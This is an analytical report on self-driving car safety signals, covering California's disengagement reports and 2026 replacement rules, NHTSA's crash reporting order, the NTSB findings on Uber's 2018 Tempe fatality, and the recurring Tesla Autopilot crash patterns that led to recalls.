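In a second model, the probability that the car rather than the driver initiated a disengagement rose by 0.014 with each extra month of testing. This could mean that the software was getting better at detecting situations it couldn't handle, or that drivers were becoming more trusting, which would have the opposite implication for safety. According to the same study, a simpler version of its statistical method could lead to wrong interpretations.

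A crash by a Pony.ai test car in October 2021 shows a more direct connection. The driving system shut down, and within 2.5 seconds the car hit a road divider and a traffic sign. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) traced the shutdown to a tiny rounding discrepancy, which a diagnostic program could misread as an error in the car's location. If an alert driver had been at the wheel, the shutdown might have appeared in the annual report as just another disengagement. The DMV required a safety driver when it later reinstated Pony.ai's permit.

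### What the reports were good for

The Pony.ai crash suggests that the reports' individual entries were more useful than the totals. Many companies recorded the reason for each disengagement and whether the car or the driver had initiated it, and some gave the driver's reaction time. An engineer can act on an entry about misread traffic lights, and a regulator can check whether the fault recurs after a repair. They can do little with a figure such as 5,000 miles between takeovers, but some companies supplied only totals.

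Miles per disengagement is also more informative for tracking one company over time than for comparing companies, provided the company keeps the same definition of a disengagement and tests on the same roads. Google's self-driving project, which became Waymo, averaged 1,244 miles per disengagement in its first report, 11,154 in 2018 and 29,945 in 2020. An improvement this large is unlikely to have come entirely from changes in how disengagements were counted, especially as Waymo went on to run cars with nobody at the wheel.

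Then in 2021 Waymo's score dropped to 7,965 miles per disengagement. The 2020 figure was based on only 21 disengagements, so chance alone could have put it anywhere between about 20,000 and 48,000 miles, but the 2021 score was below even that range. Waymo began carrying selected members of the public in San Francisco that year, and harder streets are a more plausible explanation for the drop than software that became nearly four times worse. A regulator watching for a falling score would have received a false alarm, though it might still have been useful if it prompted someone to ask Waymo what had changed.

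### The federal crash reports

The main federal source of warnings records crashes rather than disengagements. Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required named companies to report certain crashes involving self-driving cars or cars with driver assistance that steers and controls speed at the same time. The system must have been on at some point in the 30 seconds before the crash, so a company can't leave out a crash like Pony.ai's because the software handed over control just before impact.

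The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. Companies have five days to report a crash if someone died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For self-driving cars, the five-day deadline also applies if a vehicle had to be towed.

Companies report less serious crashes monthly, and only for self-driving cars. The 2025 amendment added a threshold of $1,000 in expected property damage. Below that, a company must still report a crash if its car hit something or was the only vehicle involved. This mainly removes minor bumps in which another vehicle hit the self-driving car. The amendment also ended the one-day deadline for reporting the most serious crashes, eliminated most duplicate reports by different companies, and dropped the monthly filings from companies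 with nothing to report.

NHTSA estimates that these changes cut the annual reporting work from 31,319 hours to 19,208. They also make crash counts from before and after June 2025 harder to compare, since a fall in reported minor crashes could come from the changed threshold. In *Transportation Department Keeps in Place Vital Car Crash Reporting Program* (2025), Consumer Reports welcomed the programme's survival but criticised NHTSA for not doing more about companies that underreport.

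NHTSA's May 2026 notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities*, calls the order an "early-warning mechanism" for safety defects. The agency declined to require companies to report near misses because that would be more work for them. It also declined to require total mileage, and said the order wasn't designed for comparing technologies.

The federal data therefore lack a measure of exposure, so the crash counts can't be used to rank the companies. Reports filed under the order can still alert investigators to an unusual crash or several similar ones, and NHTSA can then ask for the mileage. But this warning comes only after a crash, later than a disengagement report could provide one. The federal regulatory agenda published by OMB, the White House budget office, lists a planned rulemaking in which NHTSA would identify measures to predict safety outcomes as well as track them.

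### California's replacement

When the DMV proposed its new rules in April 2025, the industry was united against expanding disengagement reports. Companies argued that drivers often disengage for routine reasons and that other measures have a closer connection to safety. The DMV accepted this and dropped the reports from the final rules of 28 April 2026. For test cars, the California DMV's *Order to Adopt* requires the following instead:

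| Report | Test cars covered | What the company must report |
|---|---|---|
| System failures | With a driver | Takeovers in response to a malfunction that stops the system from driving reliably |
| Immobilizations | Without a driver | Stops in a traffic lane after which the car can't continue and a person must retrieve or drive it |
| Hard braking | Both | Braking harder than 5 m/s² for at least half a second and slowing by at least 3 m/s, on roads with limits of 35 mph or more |
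| Miles | Both | Miles driven in autonomous mode |
| Crashes | Both | California crashes that meet the federal criteria |

All the reports except those on crashes are monthly. The monthly duties began 120 days after the rules took effect, which was 26 August 2026 counting from 28 April. According to the Assembly's briefing, all the new duties except the braking reports also cover cars in commercial service. This closes much of the gap that had left out Waymo's passengers. The state's utilities commission, which separately regulates robotaxi services, keeps its own requirements (Covington, *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment*, 2026).

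The new rules also settle the argument over simulators by requiring companies to report every takeover in response to a system failure, whatever a simulation predicts would have happened next. But companies still have to decide whether there was a failure. Suppose a car's sensors and computers are all working, but it hasn't recognised a cyclist, and the driver grabs the wheel. This may be the most important kind of takeover to know about, yet a company could argue that nothing malfunctioned and leave it out. The DMV could argue the opposite, because its definition includes "degraded" performance and its list of causes includes other road users' actions. Whether companies report these takeovers will largely depend on which reading the DMV enforces.

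Reporting hard braking depends less on judgment, because the car measures it. For each event, the company must report the distance to the object that triggered the braking, how fast the car was approaching it, and what kind of object the system perceived. The company may answer that the system recognised no object, which should help to identify cars that brake for nothing. The 35 mph limit is a serious drawback because it excludes many of the slower city streets where robotaxis work. The DMV chose it because unexpected braking is more likely to cause a collision on faster roads. The DMV also dropped a proposal to make companies explain the causes of each event, after they objected to the work involved.

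The reports may also miss some long stops. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times, and one emergency dispatcher who called the company spent 53 minutes on hold. Under the new definition, a stop counts as an immobilization only if the car can't continue and needs a person to retrieve or drive it, so a car that blocked a junction for ten minutes and then resumed on its own might be left out.

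Comparisons between companies will also remain difficult. Each failure, immobilization and braking event comes with coordinates precise to about 11 metres, but the mileage reports give only totals. Researchers will see that a company's cars brake hard at a particular junction, but not how often they drive through it. Reporting miles by road type would largely fix this, and the companies presumably have the data.

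The numbers now matter more in licensing, too. A company seeking to extend driverless testing to new areas or faster roads must report the previous year's system failures and hard-braking events in its application. This is a sensible use of the data, but it gives companies a stronger reason to interpret "malfunction" narrowly or to program cars to keep their braking just below the threshold.

The DMV can restrict a company immediately if it finds an "imminent hazard", meaning a substantial likelihood of severe injury before an investigation could finish. It banned Waymo from freeways on those grounds, according to *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Kelety, 2026). The rules don't set a number of failures at which testing must stop.

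## Uber's test cars before the Tempe death

When Uber tested self-driving cars in Arizona, the state required neither a permit nor safety data such as California's disengagement reports. At 9:58 pm on 18 March 2018, one of these cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a street in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. The Drive's *Uber Ignored Multiple Warnings Ahead of Fatal Self-Driving Car Crash, Report Says* calls it the first known death involving a self-driving car.

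The fullest account of the crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board, the independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents.

### What the car detected

The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving software. It was travelling at about 45 mph, the speed limit, and its one operator was supposed to watch the road and take over if the software made a mistake. The radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet away.

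| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Software's classification | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 45 | Unknown object | Static, not in the car's path |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | 45 | Vehicle or unknown object, alternating | Static, or moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | 45 | Bicycle | Static, then moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 44 | Unknown object | Static, partly in the car's path; plan to steer around it |
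| 1.2 | 43 | Bicycle | In the car's path; emergency recognised, braking suppressed |
| 0.2 | 41 | Bicycle | Alert sounds; gradual slowdown planned |

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, and its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time her classification changed, the software discarded her previous positions, so it could not detect that she was moving steadily towards the car's lane.

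Uber's software also delayed its response to emergencies, a feature Uber called action suppression. If avoiding a collision required braking harder than a set limit, the software waited one second so that a false alarm could clear or the operator could take over. It did not alert the operator when the delay began. After the delay, it would brake hard only if doing so could still prevent the collision. In the Tempe crash, hard braking could no longer do so, so the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown.

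Volvo's emergency braking might have helped, but Uber's system switched it off in self-driving mode. This was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes weren't designed to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming ideal sensors. Its emergency braking prevented a collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three.

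The operator was streaming a television show on her phone throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she looked down towards the phone 34% of the time. She looked down again about 6 seconds before the impact, looked up 1 second before, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to react and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

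The crash therefore required the software and the person supervising it to fail at the same time. An earlier signal could have pointed to either failure, or only to general problems in the programme.

| First available | Signal | Who held it | Lead time | What it pointed to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2016 onwards | 37 crashes and incidents | Uber | Up to 18 months | Mostly other drivers' mistakes |
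| December 2016 | Cars running red lights | The public | 15 months | Weak software |
| March 2017 | Very frequent interventions | Uber, then the press | 12 months | Weak software that relied heavily on operators |
| April 2017 onwards | Operators using phones | Uber's supervisors | Up to 11 months | Inattentive operators |
| About mid-2017 | Pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks | Uber's operators and trainers | About 9 months | This kind of crossing |
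| Autumn 2017 | Staff concerns about having one operator per car | Uber's managers | About 5 months | Weaker supervision |
| 13 March 2018 | A manager's email | Seven executives and lawyers | 5 days | Poor supervision and a weak programme |

### Thirty-seven crashes and incidents

Between September 2016 and March 2018, Uber's test cars had 37 other crashes and incidents while in self-driving mode. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the test car, 25 times from behind and eight times from the side. In two more, a pedestrian vandalised a stationary test car.

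In the remaining two events, the test car hit something. In one, the operator swerved to avoid an oncoming vehicle and struck a parked car, so he or she was at least paying attention. In the other, the test car hit a bent bollard that stuck out from a bicycle lane into its path. This is the only event on the list that resembles the Tempe crash, since the car failed to avoid an unusual object partly in its lane. Whether it was a precursor depends on how the software had classified the bollard, which the NTSB doesn't report.

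The total of 37 collisions is a poor measure of the danger to pedestrians, and trying to reduce the total could have increased that danger. If some of the 25 rear-end collisions happened because a test car braked unnecessarily, the obvious remedy would be to make the software more reluctant to brake.

Running red lights was a clearer sign of faulty software. *At Uber, Troubling Signs Were Rampant Long Before a Fatal Self-Driving Crash* (Morris, 2018) reports that Uber blamed a human driver when its cars ran red lights in San Francisco, but two months later it emerged that the driving system was at fault. That was a good reason to distrust both the software and Uber's first account of its failures, but it had nothing to do with detecting pedestrians.

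### Thirteen miles per intervention

Uber tracked how far its cars drove between operator interventions. In one week of March 2017, the average was about 0.67 miles on Scottsdale Road in Arizona and 1.3 miles on another route, according to BuzzFeed News' *Internal Metrics Show How Often Uber's Self-Driving Cars Need Human Help*. A year later, Uber was struggling to reach its target of 13 miles, according to company documents cited in *Uber's self-driving cars were struggling before Arizona crash* (Wakabayshi, 2018). Waymo's cars averaged nearly 5,600 miles between interventions in California.

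The comparison with Waymo exaggerates the gap, because California's rule let companies leave out routine takeovers. Uber also had a narrower measure, which counted only takeovers to avoid a situation that could cause harm or damage, according to IBTimes UK's *Leaked documents reveal how often self-driving Ubers need human intervention*. That measure would have made the comparison fairer.

Uber's operators had to intervene often, even with a generous allowance for definitions. The reported difficulties were with construction zones and tall vehicles, so the fault that killed Herzberg could not be identified from the intervention rate. But the rate was evidence of how much depended on the operators. For example, if an operator has to intervene to prevent a serious failure once every 1,000 miles and misses one in 100 of those interventions, the car will have a serious failure about every 100,000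 miles. If the operator misses one in ten, it will have one about every 10,000 miles.

Uber's own operator training was a warning that more closely matched the software's flaw. Uber used motorised dummies to prepare operators for pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely met such pedestrians on the road. By the time of the crash, the fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times. Uber therefore knew that the hazard was common, but its software had no way to anticipate it. Comparing the training course with the software's design would have revealed the problem without a statistical model.

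### Evidence about the operators

Uber banned operators from using phones, and each car had a camera facing the operator. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber examined footage and caught 18 operators breaking the rule. This was a firing offence under its disciplinary policy, but Uber dismissed only nine and retrained the other nine.

Of all the signals, this one pointed most directly to what the operator did in Tempe, but it doesn't show how common the behaviour was. Uber told the NTSB that its checks were infrequent and usually followed a report of a possible violation. It kept records only of checks that found a violation, so there is no way to tell what share of checks the 18 violations represent.

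The signal also didn't identify the operator who would crash. She had driven the route 73 times in self-driving mode, no colleague had reported her, and she had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone at Uber had reviewed her footage before the crash. On the night of the crash, the camera recorded her looking down for 26.5 seconds straight on the same stretch of road, about 23 minutes before she hit Herzberg. A system monitoring the video live would have had time to intervene.

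Uber had meanwhile weakened its supervision. In September and October 2017 it went from two operators per car to one, after fitting a tablet that made unusual events easier to log. According to Business Insider's *Uber removed the second backup driver from its self-driving cars*, this doubled the miles that a pair of drivers could cover, and a safety driver emailed the head of the unit with concerns. The second operator had helped watch the road and had probably deterred the driver from watching television. Uber's reporting scheme also relied partly on colleagues, who were no longer in the car.

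Psychologists call this loss of vigilance automation complacency, and the NTSB notes that it gets worse as failures become rarer. Visual Expert, a site on human factors, criticizes the Tempe police for judging the operator by data from ordinary drivers, because people who supervise automation react less well than people who are driving. The criticism is sound in general, although it applies less well to someone who had chosen to stream a show. It also means that Uber should have expected lapses even from operators who obeyed the rules.

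### The manager's email

On 13 March 2018, Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's testing operations, sent an 890-word email to the head of the self-driving unit and six other executives and lawyers. According to The Information, which obtained the email, he warned that the software was dangerous, that operators lacked proper training, and that some kept their jobs despite repeated mistakes.

Miller wrote that the cars hit something every 15,000 miles and that a car was damaged "nearly every other day" in February, according to the BBC's *Uber told self-drive cars unsafe days before accident*. The Verge's *Uber manager raised concerns about self-driving program just days before fatal collision* (2018) adds that near misses happened as often as every 100 miles.

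The crash figures are plausible for a fleet of that size. Uber's cars drove their second million miles in 100 days, a pace that would give about 280,000 miles in February. At one collision per 15,000 miles, that would mean about 19 collisions in the month, or slightly more than one every other day. The NTSB's list averages only about two events a month, but it covers only self-driving mode, while Miller may have included damage from when people were driving.

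His figures also show why near misses couldn't have predicted a particular crash. If the fleet kept up the same pace, it had driven around 3 million miles by 18 March, so one near miss every 100 miles would mean about 30,000 before the first death. They were a reason to change how Uber ran its tests, but not to expect a death that week. The absence of deaths until then wasn't reassuring either, because by the rule of three it was compatible with a death rate up to about 90 times that of human drivers.

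The email's warnings only partly matched the crash. Two of its three examples were a car that drove along a sidewalk and a near collision with a car in the next lane, and neither involved a pedestrian crossing the road. The complaint about training doesn't fit the Tempe operator well, because the NTSB ruled out her experience and knowledge of the system as factors. But Miller also asked Uber to restore the second operator, which addressed the weakness that mattered in the crash five days later.

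He proposed cutting the fleet by up to 85%, stopping tests after every accident, and letting junior staff halt testing. By his account, the smaller fleet wouldn't slow development because the cars were already collecting more data than Uber needed. If he was right, even a weak warning was enough to justify the cut. Uber had time to park cars in the five days before the death, and with 254 operators for 40 vehicles in Tempe, it could have put two operators in each remaining car.

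Uber said that a manager replied to Miller and that the company planned to review his claims (Linder, 2018, *Self-driving Uber swerved onto Pittsburgh sidewalk just days before fatal crash*). Miller left three days after sending the email, according to The Drive. He later joined a company led by Anthony Levandowski, whom Uber had fired, so he may have had reasons to criticise Uber afterwards. But he wrote the email before the crash, which rules out hindsight bias, and The Information checked its claims with current and former employees.

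### Pressure for a smoother ride

Uber also counted "bad experiences", which CityLab (2018) describes as braking too hard, jerking or otherwise moving in a way that might startle passengers. Software that ignores doubtful detections will have fewer of these, which improves both its score and the ride, but it will also ignore a person if the detection is doubtful.

Several reports suggest that Uber's staff were under pressure to make this trade. A New York Times report quoted by Boing Boing (2018) said the Arizona team saw a planned visit by the chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, as a critical chance to show progress, and wanted to give him a ride without interventions. He had earlier considered closing the unit. Business Insider, citing employees and documents, reported that Uber turned off emergency braking partly to impress him. Its investigation also found that managers pressed engineers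 to make the ride smoother by not letting the car respond to everything it detected, according to Slashdot's *At an All-Hands Meeting, Uber CEO Said The Company Deserves Some Fault*.

Uber gave the NTSB a different reason for action suppression, saying that false alarms could cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. Both reasons may be true, since needless sudden braking is both uncomfortable and dangerous. The NTSB's report doesn't discuss the planned ride, so the claim about motives rests on the press reports.

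The effect on this crash is easier to estimate. The car was about 22 metres from Herzberg when the software recognised the emergency. Its existing limits capped the force of its braking and let deceleration increase by at most 5 m/s² each second. If the car had started braking immediately within those limits, the recorded speeds imply that it would still have hit her at 31 to 35 mph, instead of 39. With the faster build-up that Uber allowed after the crash, the impact speed would have been about 23 mph.

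Action suppression therefore made the collision worse but didn't cause it. For the four seconds before suppression began, the software had failed to predict that Herzberg would enter the car's path. The NTSB attributes this failure to the software discarding its tracking history and making no allowance for jaywalking. Tuning for comfort could have contributed if it also led engineers to discount uncertain objects at that earlier stage, but the NTSB's timeline doesn't show that it did.

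### What Uber changed, and what Arizona didn't

Uber stopped all road testing the day after the crash, and Arizona suspended its testing a week later. Khosrowshahi later told staff "we have screwed up", according to Business Insider's *'We have screwed up'*. Self-driving tests resumed in December 2018, eleven months before the NTSB adopted its findings, but only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh with a top speed of 25 mph.

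By then the software allowed for jaywalking and kept an object's history when its classification changed. In Uber's simulation of the Tempe crash, a September 2018 version started braking more than 4 seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the collision. Uber had also removed action suppression and kept Volvo's emergency braking on. It reported no increase in false alarms, though 25 mph is a fairly easy test.

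Each car again had two operators. A new camera system sounded a chime and notified a supervisor if the operator in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds. Any employee with a safety concern could now ask for testing to stop. Miller had proposed both the second operator and a way for junior staff to halt tests.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. It also found that Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency had contributed, and traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. At the time, Uber's self-driving unit had no safety division, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations managed safety as an extra duty and had no experience in safety management.

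In a separate statement, the NTSB's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, called the sequence of events "predictable except for the exact time and place". He was right that a death of this kind was foreseeable, because the software did not account for jaywalking and hardly anyone checked on the operators.

The NTSB also counted Arizona's insufficient oversight as a contributing factor. The state's oversight committee, set up in 2015, had met only twice, and state bodies had collected no safety data from the companies, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*. The NTSB recommended that Arizona require companies to submit a plan for managing crashes and inattentive operators, and have experts review it before testing began. When the NTSB published its report, 20 months after Herzberg's death, Arizona still let other companies test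 under the same rules as Uber.

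## Repeated crash patterns with Tesla's Autopilot

Tesla's Autopilot is a driver-assistance system that steers within a lane and controls speed, but the driver has to watch the road and is responsible for the car throughout. Uber's operators in Arizona had much the same job, except that Uber trained and paid them to do it, while Tesla's drivers are ordinary customers.

Uber's test cars had not killed anyone before the Tempe crash, so all the warning signs were indirect. Tesla's record with Autopilot shows how useful one fatal crash is as a warning of the next.

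### Two crossing trucks

On 7 May 2016, near Williston, Florida, a truck turned left across the path of a Tesla Model S. The car went under the trailer, which sheared off its roof and killed the driver. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) gives the full account. On 1 March 2019, a Model 3 went under a crossing trailer in Delray Beach, Florida, and its driver died, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*. In the table, the Delray Beach speed limit comes from Land Line's *NTSB*, and the Autopilot timing for that crash comes from Consumer Reports.

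| | Williston, 2016 | Delray Beach, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Road | Four-lane divided highway with cross traffic | Multi-lane divided highway with cross traffic |
| Speed | 74 mph in a 65 mph zone | 69 mph in a 55 mph zone |
| Automatic steering switched on | About 6 minutes before impact | 10 seconds before impact |
| Driver's engagement | Last input 1 minute 51 seconds before impact | No hands detected in the last 8 seconds |
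| Braking by car or driver | None | None |

The Williston driver had a clear view of the truck for up to 10.4 seconds. Autopilot ran for 37 minutes of his trip, and the car detected his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds in total. It showed him seven visual warnings and followed six of them with a chime. It never sounded the second, louder chime, apparently because he touched the wheel just often enough to prevent it.

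Autopilot was not designed to detect crossing traffic. According to the owner's manual, automatic steering was for highways and limited-access roads, which have ramps instead of junctions and driveways, but the software let drivers use it elsewhere. The NTSB found similar causes for both crashes: the truck driver failed to yield, the Tesla driver relied too much on the automation, and Autopilot's design allowed that overreliance.

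Between the two crashes, in September 2016, Tesla updated Autopilot to shorten the time drivers could go without touching the wheel and to lock them out of automatic steering for up to an hour after three warnings. But at highway speed with no vehicle ahead, the first warning still came only after two minutes. At Delray Beach, the car had detected no hands on the wheel for 8 seconds before the crash, so a two-minute limit could not have helped.

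In September 2017, almost 18 months before the Delray Beach crash, the NTSB asked manufacturers to stop driver-assistance systems like Autopilot from running on roads they weren't designed for. It also asked NHTSA, which regulates vehicle safety, to find a way to check that manufacturers had done this. The NTSB later found that Tesla and NHTSA's failure to act on these recommendations contributed to the crash.

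After the Williston crash, NHTSA investigated 43,781 Teslas and closed the inquiry in January 2017 without finding a defect, according to its closing summary, *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017). Autopilot had performed as designed, and no manufacturer NHTSA contacted had designed its automatic brakes to respond to crossing traffic. The inquiry left open whether drivers would keep watching the road when the design required them to.

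The Williston crash matched the later one unusually closely, and everyone concerned had almost three years to act on it. But it could not show how often such crashes would happen. Tesla's 2023 recall of Autopilot covered 2,031,220 cars, about 46 times as many as the first inquiry. Even if Autopilot had become ten times safer per mile, a fleet that much larger could have had more crashes in total. In 2017 the NTSB asked NHTSA to make manufacturers report the miles driven with these systems on, which would have helped to separate changes in the crash rate per mile from growth in the fleet.

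### A fault the driver had noticed

On 23 March 2018, between the two truck crashes, Walter Huang's Model X steered out of its lane in Mountain View, California, and hit the end of a concrete barrier at about 71 mph. He died in hospital. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* attributed the crash to Autopilot's limitations and to Huang's distraction, probably by a game on his phone.

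Huang had already complained that the car steered towards that barrier. According to NTSB documents quoted by ABC News, it did so "many times", and Huang took over each time. The car's data showed it happening at the same place four days before the crash, and in another event several weeks earlier, according to a Bloomberg report quoted by BGR. Huang's brother told a local television station, in an account carried by ABC News, that it had happened seven to ten times and that a dealership couldn't reproduce the problem. Tesla had not confirmed the dealership visit, according to CarAdvice's *Tesla Model X*.

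Huang's warning specified the failure, the direction the car steered and the place. If the fault depended on the road layout at one exit, a dealer was unlikely to reproduce it anywhere else. Driving past the barrier or checking the car's data for the times Huang described would have been a better test.

Huang's earlier corrections were near misses in which he reacted in time. They showed that the car was likely to veer there again, but not that he would always catch it, and knowing about the fault did not protect him once he looked away.

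The state of California had another warning from a previous crash, which had damaged the cushion in front of the barrier. The highway patrol had failed to report that crash, and the cushion was still damaged when Huang hit the barrier, which made his injuries worse.

### From 11 crashes to a recall

NHTSA's defect investigations usually begin with a preliminary evaluation, in which staff collect reports and question the manufacturer. If the evidence supports the concern, the agency moves to an engineering analysis, in which it studies the crashes more closely and tests the vehicles. Evidence of an unreasonable safety risk can lead to a recall, often an over-the-air update for software. If NHTSA doubts that the remedy works, it can open a recall query.

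An inquiry into Teslas that hit parked emergency vehicles went through all four stages. The later dates and counts come from NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) and *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024).

| Date | Stage | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | Preliminary evaluation | 11 crashes at emergency scenes |
| 8 June 2022 | Engineering analysis | 956 crashes reviewed by its end |
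| 12 December 2023 | Recall | 2,031,220 cars |
| 25 April 2024 | Recall query | 20 crashes in cars with the remedy |

NHTSA excluded 489 of the 956 crashes, for example because another vehicle was at fault or there was too little data. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla hit something in its path. These included the crashes into emergency vehicles, but the problem was much wider. Thirteen of the 211 crashes were fatal, killing 14 people. In one of them, in July 2023, seven years after the Williston crash, a Model Y hit the side of a turning tractor-trailer in Warrenton, Virginia.

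An attentive driver would have seen the hazard for at least five seconds in 59 of the 109 frontal crashes where investigators could measure this, according to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024). In a sample of 135 crashes, 82% of drivers either didn't brake or braked less than a second before impact. For rough comparison, drivers in the 100-Car study of ordinary driving failed to react in 34% of crashes, though that figure excludes late reactions.

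These drivers had met Tesla's requirements for staying engaged. The system mainly checked for force on the steering wheel, which drivers could apply without looking at the road. The NTSB had called wheel force a poor measure of attention in 2017.

The 956 crashes all come from the "Accident" column of the four-cell table, so they can't show whether Autopilot raised the crash rate. NHTSA also couldn't compare Tesla's count directly with other manufacturers', because Teslas report many crashes automatically, while most other manufacturers learned of crashes mainly from customers' claims. NHTSA concluded that Tesla combined weak checks on drivers' attention with a system that encouraged drivers to trust it. It based this on the circumstances of the crashes and on tests of rival systems. One difference from the rivals was that Autopilot switched off its steering when a driver adjusted the wheel,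 while the others let the driver steer and then resumed.

The repeated crashes are enough to justify a recall, even without a crash rate, because they show that the design lets drivers stop watching the road and that people die when they do. Regulators would need a crash rate to decide whether Autopilot makes driving more dangerous overall.

### Twenty crashes after the fix

Tesla disagreed with NHTSA's findings but agreed to the recall, according to Electrek (2024). The update enlarged the warnings on some models, tightened the attention checks in certain situations and suspended Autopilot for a week if drivers repeatedly ignored warnings. It also added an optional way to switch on Autopilot that made it clearer when automatic steering had stopped. By January 2026, nearly 99% of the cars had received the update, according to figures in NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026).

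NHTSA soon had doubts about the update. Its letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), lists 20 crashes in updated cars. Nine were frontal crashes, six involved a loss of grip, and in five the driver had apparently switched off the automatic steering by accident. The earlier investigation had found the same three patterns.

These crashes recurred after a fix, but their number alone doesn't show that the fix failed. In the year to August 2023, NHTSA had counted 216 crashes of these three types, or about 17 a month. The 20 crashes between the recall and late April come to between four and five a month. That lower rate doesn't establish an improvement, because the 20 were a preliminary count and covered only cars that already had the update. To find out whether the fix worked, NHTSA asked Tesla for weekly mileage with Autopilot on, separately for cars with and without the remedy.

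The tests in the letter are stronger evidence against the remedy. With the camera inside the car covered, NHTSA's engineers found that the update made no difference to when the warnings began. Owners of existing cars also had to go into a menu to select the new way of switching on Autopilot, and they could reverse the choice while driving.

### Tesla's defence

After the Mountain View crash, Tesla said that the car had detected no hands on the wheel for six seconds and that Huang had had about 150 metres of clear view. Tesla was partly right, since the NTSB also blamed his inattention. But when hundreds of crashes look alike, the manufacturer can predict that some drivers will stop paying attention, and it can design for that rather than treat each crash as one driver's lapse.

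Some crashes turn out to be the driver's doing. In June 2026, a Tesla ran into a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman. NHTSA opened a special investigation, adding to the nearly 50 it had opened into Tesla crashes since 2016, according to The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026). A month later, the Associated Press's *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026) reported that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down.

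Tesla also defends Autopilot by citing its crash rate. The company has said that Autopilot "unequivocally makes the world safer", and it now promotes its more advanced software, Full Self-Driving, as having nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers. NHTSA noted in 2024 that Tesla's published Autopilot rates typically counted crashes in which an airbag or similar device deployed. Only 18% of police-reported crashes involve an airbag deployment. Tesla can also miss severe crashes, for example if the impact breaks the car's antenna.

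The choice of comparison matters a great deal. In a hypothetical example, human drivers have one police-reported crash per million miles on freeways and four on other roads, and a driver-assistance system has the same crash rate as human drivers on each type of road.

| | Human drivers | Driver-assistance system |
|---|---|---|
| Share of miles on freeways | 50% | 90% |
| Police-reported crashes per million miles | 2.5 | 1.3 |
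| Crashes with airbags, at 18% | 0.45 | 0.23 |

Comparing Autopilot's airbag crashes with all reported crashes by human drivers makes Autopilot look almost 11 times safer. Counting only airbag crashes for both reduces that to 1.9 times, and comparing only freeway driving eliminates the advantage.

Tesla's reports on Full Self-Driving now separate highway miles from others. But *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of the company, argues that crashes have grown faster than mileage. By its count, Tesla driver-assistance crashes in which airbags deployed rose 160% on highways, to 536, and 186% on other roads, to 414, in the first nine months of 2026.

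Even a fair comparison of crash rates would measure the software and the driver supervising it together. A supervised system can have a good crash rate because drivers keep intervening to prevent crashes, so the rate is weak evidence of how the software would perform alone.

### Full Self-Driving and the robotaxis

Full Self-Driving handles city streets as well as highways but, like Autopilot, requires a driver to supervise it in customers' cars. NHTSA opened an inquiry in October 2024 after four crashes in poor visibility. A year later it opened another, covering 2.88 million cars. The second inquiry began with 58 reports of traffic violations, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people, according to Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026). In six of the crashes, the car entered a junction on a red light and hit another vehicle. Some owners complained that Tesla had not fixed the problem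 and, in some cases, had not acknowledged it.

*Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes federal records of three more fatal crashes in which Autopilot or Full Self-Driving was reportedly on. The public versions of these records are redacted, so it is hard for outsiders to check whether the crashes repeat an earlier pattern.

No passenger is responsible for the driving in Tesla's driverless robotaxis. On 3 September 2026, the company began commercial service in Austin with the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals. The same day, NHTSA opened an inquiry into how Tesla certified that the car meets federal standards (NHTSA, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026).

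On 23 September, NHTSA received a petition from a member of the public alleging that Tesla's robotaxis were speeding in active school zones, with links to three videos. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists four reports and no crashes. Videos can show that a car sped past a school but not how often this happens, which Tesla could check in its own logs before anyone is hurt.

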